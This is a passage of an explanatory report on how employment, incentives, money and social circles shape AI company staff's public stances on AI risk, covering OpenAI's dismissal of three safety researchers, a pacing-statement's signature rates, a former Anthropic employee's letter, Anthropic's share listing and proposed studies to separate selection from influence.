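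Antitrust law treats workers more leniently than companies, as Alexander claims. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour isn't a commodity, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that a union acting in its own interest is exempt as long as it doesn't combine with outsiders such as employers. In 1945 the Court denied that exemption to a New York electricians' union that had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out competing equipment. Two groups of researchers who planned a stoppage by themselves would have a reasonable defence, though it would be stronger if they were protecting their jobs. If Altman and Amodei had quietly encouraged the stoppage because their companies couldn't legally agree to a pause, it would look much more like the 1945 case.

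Alexander admits that his example may be on the edge of legality. He would welcome it anyway, because the publicity would help and a court might not rule before AGI arrives. Employees who followed it would therefore be relying partly on the courts being slow.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). All three had recently expressed alarm in public. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

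The fullest account is a later Wall Street Journal investigation, which appears in Mint as *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Balesni and others wrote a proposal that companies avoid designs that stop people from reading a model's reasoning. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI also gave him permission to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar proposal, and Balesni gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR had hired Greenblatt.

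On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

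Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* gives the reasons that Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they heard for their firing. Korbak's was how he had communicated with METR, Balesni's was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang's was opening an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he got nothing in writing and believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

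On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. It urged the company to let in outside monitors as promised and to keep its models' reasoning readable, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. The company said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that it had found a further breach their letter didn't mention, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel, that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

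Wiblin thinks the reasons look like pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person. The differences alone prove little, since three people can break three different rules. One investigation could also easily end in simultaneous meetings. But OpenAI's statement about the email undercuts the only reason Wang says she was given, and the company still hasn't said what the further breach was. Alexander writes that the accusations now seem to be false, but no one outside OpenAI can know that. OpenAI may have been honestly looking for a leak, yet suspected these three because talking to outsiders was part of their work.

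Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reported that OpenAI had also fired two safety researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. It was unclear then, too, what they had leaked. Whether or not the allegations in either case were true, an employee who can't tell what got three colleagues fired has a reason to avoid anything similar. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or speak to third parties.

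The three may have had some influence before they left. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. Pachocki later worried publicly about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. After the dismissals OpenAI agreed that the whole industry, including itself, should commit to keeping models monitorable, and in November its leaders made monitoring the basis of their first proposed limit. But OpenAI was already researching the subject, and its promise to embed outside assessors came before the letter. According to Understanding AI, it had also recently changed its models in a way that may make their reasoning less transparent. The researchers may have strengthened these commitments, but the public record can't show that they caused them.

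Coxon's resignation, the most influential exit of the year, can be traced partly to someone who stayed at a rival company. Coxon called METR's report on the Hugging Face attack a "holy s—" moment and resigned less than two weeks after it came out. METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, and Korbak, who had argued for more outside access, was the OpenAI employee who worked with it most closely on the technical side.

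### Evidence that would decide between them

Dated internal records would help most in showing whether staff objections changed a company's position. Researchers' complaints deserve little credit for OpenAI's change if its policy team had recommended supporting the California bill before they complained, but a lot if executives reversed a written decision after meeting with them. Journalists or a congressional committee could obtain such records, and the companies could publish some of them without revealing how their models work.

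Resignations are supposed to influence companies mainly by making them fear losing talent, and hiring data could test this. If it is true, more candidates should have turned Anthropic down after 8 September, or asked for safety commitments before accepting. The analysis would have to account for the company's upcoming share sale, which gave people a strong reason to join or stay whatever they thought of Coxon.

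To test whether the October dismissals made speaking up riskier, OpenAI could compare how many safety concerns staff raised, and how often they contacted approved outside groups, in the months before and after. A sharp fall would suggest that speaking up had become riskier, though a rise might mean only that staff had more to worry about. An independent review of the three cases would show employees which conduct is safe.

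Organisers of a stoppage could test employees' power by asking researchers at several companies to pledge in confidence to stop work if their employer crossed a stated line, and publishing the number of pledges from each company. If a company dropped a planned design soon after the pledges reached a published threshold, while a similar company with few pledges went ahead, that would be much better evidence of employees' power than another letter.

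## How employers, money and social circles shape the stance

The July statement on pacing attracted about five times as large a share of staff at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind. Worried people may be more likely to choose Anthropic, or working there may make people worried or just make it easier to say so. The right explanation affects how far outsiders should trust what staff say, and what might change staff members' minds.

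### Four mechanisms

Selection means people join employers they already agree with. Incentives are the rewards and penalties attached to a stance, such as salary, shares, visas and future jobs. A researcher on an American H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, so a public quarrel with an employer is riskier for them than for a citizen. Motivated reasoning means adopting beliefs that justify one's own position. Social pressure includes fear of seeming alarmist, deference to respected peers and loyalty to a group.

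| Mechanism | When the view appears | Private and public views | After the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before the job | The same | No change |
| Incentives | When the reward or threat begins | Different, if honesty is costly | Public statements change quickly |
| Motivated reasoning | Gradually, after joining | The same | The belief fades slowly, if at all |
| Social pressure | When respected peers take a side | Different, until others speak | Depends on the new circle |

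Several of these influences can affect the same person. Someone may join a company because they share its fears about AI, then gradually accept its reasons for racing to build it.

Good experimental evidence shows that a role alone can change a belief. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of students played the two sides of a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to settle it. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so selection could not explain the results. Pairs who knew their roles before reading the evidence failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards. The students had evidently interpreted the same evidence differently, even though they earned a bonus for predicting the judge's award accurately. Years in a real job could have a larger effect, but some changes in engineers' beliefs come from facts they learn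 at work.

### The signature rates

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask, who founded the non-profit OpenMined, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. Zvi reproduces his figures:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers are unreliable because LinkedIn counts everyone who lists a company as their employer, which can include contractors and former staff, and misses anyone without a profile. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, says Anthropic had 5,300 employees in November. That is fewer than LinkedIn showed in July, although the company had presumably grown in between. If Anthropic had 4,500 staff in July, its signing rate was about 12%.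 The figure of 10,219 for Google presumably covers little beyond DeepMind, since Google as a whole employs far more people, but some of the signatories may work in other parts of Google.

Trask probably counted some people twice, because he searched the statement's web page for each company's name, which would also find the names in signatories' comments. His three totals add up to 1,095, and the plain-text copy of the list made that day had 1,134 entries. That would leave only 39 for Meta and everyone else, yet Zvi mentions a substantial number from Meta. The list could instead have grown between the two counts.

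Counting errors probably don't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI would match Anthropic's rate only if it had about 3,600 staff, roughly a third of the number on LinkedIn. A bigger problem is that nobody has published how many people the organisers asked. They had collected almost all the names before the announcement, and Zvi thinks they concentrated on senior people. Suppose they approached 20% of Anthropic's staff and 7% of OpenAI's, and half of those they asked at each company signed. The rates would then be 10% and 3.5%, very close to Trask's, even if the two workforces held the same opinions.

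If the gap is real, all four mechanisms can explain it with some added assumptions. Anthropic advertises itself to worried people, so selection would produce a high signing rate there. The companies also rank in the same order by signing rate as by how openly their leaders approved of the statement. Amodei signed it. OpenAI endorsed it, but Zvi's list of prominent signatories doesn't include Altman, and Zvi reports no endorsement from Google. Signing was therefore safest at Anthropic, as an incentive explanation requires, and most in line with what respected colleagues were doing, as a social pressure explanation requires.

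Motivated reasoning explains the gap less well. According to the statement, competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone, which is a comforting thought for anyone who works at a company in the race. But this applies to staff at all three companies, so Anthropic's employees would have to need that comfort more, perhaps because more of them think the work is dangerous.

The anonymous signatures are more revealing, because nearly a quarter of the people on the list withheld their names from a very mild request. Selection and motivated reasoning don't explain why they would hide, so many were probably worried about how an employer, an immigration officer or strangers online would react. Many anonymous entries must show an employer, because 867 people gave their names and Trask attributed 1,095 signatures to the three companies. Researchers could therefore compare the share of anonymous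 signatures at each company. A much higher share at Google would suggest that its staff felt less safe signing, and that Trask's gap partly reflects fear.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, describes how the belief in staying ahead had affected his judgement.

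Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people. But if they believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it in the lead becomes an altruistic goal, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. At first Anthropic wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

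This creates a reason to think badly of other companies, especially OpenAI, because Anthropic would lose much of its justification for racing if OpenAI were trustworthy. Zarkesh thinks the same pressure affects individuals, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. As competitors came to share more of Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work did harm. He says he did not realize how much his reasoning had been motivated until he had left.

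He worries most about how this affects negotiations on pacing. Companies guard their perplexity figures closely, so he considers OpenAI's decision to publish its own an act of good faith. He concedes that OpenAI may prefer a perplexity-based limit because it would suit OpenAI, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. Reasonable people can object to any mechanism, and even Anthropic may struggle to tell its good objections from its self-serving ones. According to IT Home's *Anthropic 离职研究员*, which relays a Business Insider report, he thought Amodei was dismissive of the disclosure because his essay gave it one sentence.

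Zarkesh's accusation of motivated reasoning is more credible than most because he partly accuses himself. He gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, so he doesn't sound like someone with a simple grudge. As an employee of nearly two years, he presumably owns vested shares, in which case his criticism goes against his financial interest.

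But he had begun to doubt Anthropic before he resigned, so his departure is also an example of selection. If doubters leave, the people who remain will agree more, even if nobody has changed anyone's mind. He then spent three months in hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, people in AI safety and journalists. Those circles have their own biases, and someone who has given up a good job has a reason to believe leaving was right. His distrust of OpenAI may also have been partly justified, even if he had a selfish motive for it.

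Researchers could test his account. If it is right, Anthropic's staff should trust OpenAI's leaders less than equally well-informed outsiders do, and the gap should widen the longer staff stay and narrow after they leave.

Other reports suggest that beliefs spread from Anthropic's leadership. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post profile that describes how Amodei leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?* reports that a former employee told the Post that many colleagues thought it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power, because they believed they were building AI for everyone's benefit. Zarkesh described the culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there. Staff may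 still defer to Amodei because they think he is usually right, which would be a reasonable way to form a view on a hard question. But if they all defer to him, their agreement adds little evidence beyond his own judgment.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid guilt over harmful acts, such as comparing themselves with somebody worse or claiming that the harm serves a noble purpose. Zarkesh describes something close to both. No published study appears to have measured moral disengagement among staff at frontier companies. Measuring it fairly with a questionnaire would be difficult, because "our rivals are less careful" is one of the excuses Bandura described but may also be true.

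### The taboo on alarm

Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, told the New York Times that people had long avoided speaking too publicly about the danger because they feared seeming too alarmist or extreme. He said he saw "a bit of a dam break" after Coxon resigned in September 2026.

Under a taboo of this kind, people would express alarm in private but stay quiet in public, and many would speak at once after someone went first. The Irish Times report contains some evidence of this pattern. An Anthropic employee told colleagues in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we’ve all been saying". Nine people said that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met after the Hugging Face attack, weeks before the resignation, to discuss what to do. Many at those meetings agreed that AI was moving too fast. Within four days of Coxon's posts, at least three researchers who were still employed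 had publicly expressed alarm or called for a slowdown.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a silent group can all start speaking out without anyone's opinion changing. Suppose ten researchers are equally worried. The first will speak whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to nine. The first prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the first researcher also needs one colleague to go first, nobody speaks, although the group is just as worried. On this account, outsiders who judged opinion inside the companies by what staff said in public could have been badly wrong until September.

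However, the taboo can't have covered every mention of extinction, because the heads of three frontier companies had signed the 2023 statement about it. Leahy's account is more plausible if the taboo was on ordinary employees sounding frightened or demanding that their own company slow down. The July statement, which left extinction out, is consistent with that.

A rival explanation is that people became more worried after the Hugging Face attack. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed "are now sounding terrified", which could mean that they are more afraid or that they are more open about their fears. Leahy has an interest in the second reading because his organisation looks stronger if people had kept quiet out of fear of speaking out rather than disagreement. Private messages from before July could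 settle the matter. If the same people were already telling friends that AI might kill everyone, the taboo explains most of the change.

Some staff may fall silent again if OpenAI's October dismissals have made them more afraid to speak. In Granovetter's threshold model, each person would then need to see a few more colleagues speak out before doing so themselves.

### Funders and the safety community

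People outside the companies also have funders and social circles. Coefficient Giving, which the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz formed, is a major funder of AI safety work. According to KSL, the organization has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to AI safety and other causes, including global health. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though a higher share price could still give them more to donate.

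The personal ties are just as close. Carlsmith worked at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, before he joined Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A researcher who lives on grants might reasonably hesitate to attack a company with so many links to the field's main funder.

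But funders' investments don't reliably predict what their grantees say. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause and then for a ban on superintelligence, even though such policies could lower the value of Anthropic's shares.

People have argued about the wider safety community more than they have measured it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes two stereotyped camps, one that worries about extinction and one that worries about present harms such as discrimination. It reports that critics in the second camp say the first comes mostly from a few elite universities and similar social backgrounds, and so mistakes its own concerns for humanity's. The paper doesn't endorse the stereotype, but it accepts that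 the two communities have distinct cultures and in many cases have had little to do with each other.

Bristow and colleagues warn about sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions line up with their group. This suggests a test of social influence. The chance of losing control of AI has little to do with whether companies should pay artists for training data. If people's views on one strongly predict their views on the other, even among people with similar politics and expertise, their social circles probably explain part of the link.

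They also describe a difference over responsibility. The extinction camp is stereotyped as believing that competition and geopolitics put much of the future beyond any developer's control, while the other camp holds developers responsible for what they build. The first belief is convenient for people who build AI, and Sun found it widespread among them. But MIRI's members, who earn nothing from building AI, are reportedly just as pessimistic and still campaign for a halt. So the belief isn't necessarily an excuse for building AI, though it can easily become one.

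### What the share listing changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. About 5,100 employees, 96% of the workforce, became millionaires, according to Mother Jones' *The Anthropic IPO was a massive wealth transfer* (2026). The seven co-founders each held roughly $18–20 billion in shares at the offer price. By the following Tuesday the shares had fallen below that price, leaving the company worth a little over $1 trillion, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

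Much of this wealth is still on paper, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, any measure that lowered Anthropic's share price would also reduce their wealth. This doesn't necessarily give them a financial reason to oppose slowing down. When the shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, an employee with $3 million in locked shares gained almost half a million dollars on paper. A stop order against Anthropic alone would presumably lower the share price.

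Once they can sell, the incentive partly reverses, because someone with $3 million can afford to resign or annoy their employer. If money has been keeping people quiet, more of them should leave or speak frankly soon after the restriction ends. If the cause is motivated reasoning, much less should change, because people who have come to believe in the company won't stop believing on the day they can sell. Some will leave just to retire, so the number who criticise the company is a better measure than the number who leave, especially if it rises faster than at OpenAI, whose staff don't face the same date.

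The money may also change who applies. In the summer, Amodei was reportedly worried that new recruits weren't joining for the mission (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*). If he was right, later recruits should be less concerned about extinction than earlier ones were when they arrived. In a survey that compared only new and long-serving staff, this change in hiring could look like an effect of years at the company.

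Money from the shares can also reach politics through charity. The founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, which KSL values at $112 billion at the offer price, but in its filing the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions". Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of shares. Many people expect much of the money to go to causes favoured by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. But Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of just over 60 current and former employees who have taken a well-known pledge from the movement to give away 10% of their income. That number equals about 1% of the current workforce, so the movement's influence probably comes mainly through founders and senior staff.

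If even a small part of this money goes to AI safety groups, they will depend more on people whose wealth came from Anthropic. A non-profit that wants to criticise the company will have to consider how future donors might react, much as an employee considers how a manager might react.

The listing has had little time to change political giving, and most of the record comes from before it:

- Dario and Daniela Amodei gave almost entirely to Democrats, including the maximum to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, according to Freedom Bunker's *Republicans Fear Anthropic’s IPO Will Create ‘200 George Soroses’* (2026).
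- Their five co-founders each gave thousands of dollars in 2026 to the company's political action committee, which supports candidates of both parties.
- Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported in July.
- One co-founder, Tom Brown, has recently become a donor to Republican causes, according to Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*.
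- Anthropic itself gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts in California just before the midterms, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026).

The 2020 donations predate Anthropic, so the company's interests can't explain them. Those interests more plausibly explain Brown's gifts, given the company's conflict with a Republican administration, but he may also have changed his mind about politics.

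Republican insiders fear much larger sums. One anonymous source told the New York Post that the listing would create "200 George Soroses", after the financier who has given billions to progressive causes. That exaggerates what has happened so far, but the potential sums are large. One per cent of the founders' shares at the offer price would be worth more than $1.2 billion, nearly three times the $446 million that Musk spent on the midterms. If most of that went to one party, support for AI safety could become partisan, with some people accepting or rejecting it according to how they vote.

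### Interests and arguments

These influences don't show that anyone's argument is wrong. If a company's lobbyist says that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss dangerous small models, whether that is true doesn't depend on who pays the lobbyist. A speaker's interests matter when people can't check a claim and have to rely on the speaker, as legislators do when an insider tells them how close a company is to automating its research.

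The value of such testimony depends on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that slowing alone is useless. If an executive has a 90% chance of saying so when it is true and an 80% chance when it is false, hearing the executive say it should raise the legislator's estimate only to 53%. A researcher who would lose money and friends by saying it might have a 50% chance of doing so if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so hearing it from the researcher should raise the estimate to 83%. This is why Coxon's forgone shares made his warning more persuasive.

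The rule also applies to campaigners. An organisation that exists to prevent extinction would lose its donors and its purpose if it concluded the risk was tiny. Its staff have friends in the movement, and some have books or newsletters to sell. People who have resigned from a frontier company want to believe they were right to leave. A campaigner's high p(doom) is therefore weaker evidence than the same number from someone who would prefer a low one. Alexander's criticism of unilateral stops deserves extra attention because it annoyed people who share his wish for a global pause.

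AI companies have far more money at stake than campaigners, but bias doesn't grow in proportion to pay. Someone who has spent twenty years warning about AI on a modest salary may find it harder to change their mind than an engineer who could easily switch companies.

Evidence that Anthropic's staff mean what they say can't rule out motivated reasoning either, because people who engage in it sincerely believe their conclusions. In a debate that Albergotti cites, the commentator Liron Shapira agreed that the staff were genuinely concerned, but thought this made the company's mission hypocritical. He argued that by building AI while treating its safety as a manageable problem, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

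### Separating selection from influence

Researchers could test whether employers change people's views or attract and hire people who already hold them by surveying people before they apply for jobs and again for several years afterwards. They would need to recruit the participants themselves, from graduate programmes and conferences, so that no employer saw the answers. The best comparison would be between candidates a company hired and candidates it narrowly rejected, because the two groups should start out very similar.

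Suppose the study asks whether governments should be able to halt a company's next model, and gets these invented results:

| Share in favour | Before applying | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hired by the company | 60% | 45% |
| Narrowly rejected | 60% | 55% |
| Never applied | 35% | 30% |

Applicants start 25 points above people who never apply, which is the effect of selection. Support then falls by 15 points among those hired and by 5 among those rejected, so the job lowers it by 10. A survey taken only at the end would show the company's staff 15 points more favourable than people who never applied. Readers might conclude that working there increases support for regulation, although in this example the job reduces it.

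Detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 400 people in each group, which is feasible when companies are hiring by the thousand. Most rejected candidates would probably join another AI company, so the study would compare working for one employer with taking the next best offer, rather than with staying out of the industry. The researchers would also have to keep following people who quit, or they would miss those like Zarkesh whose views had changed the most.

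The same study could help distinguish the kinds of influence. If people's answers change when their shares vest or their visas turn into permanent residence, incentives are probably influencing them. To detect social pressure, the researchers could randomly ask some participants for statements they would sign publicly and others for confidential answers, then compare the two. Motivated reasoning is the hardest to isolate, because new employees also learn things that outsiders don't know. The researchers could show staff at two companies the same safety report, changing the developer's name at random. If Anthropic's staff found a failure more alarming when it was attributed to OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff found it more alarming when it was attributed to Anthropic, inside knowledge of the report would not explain the difference.
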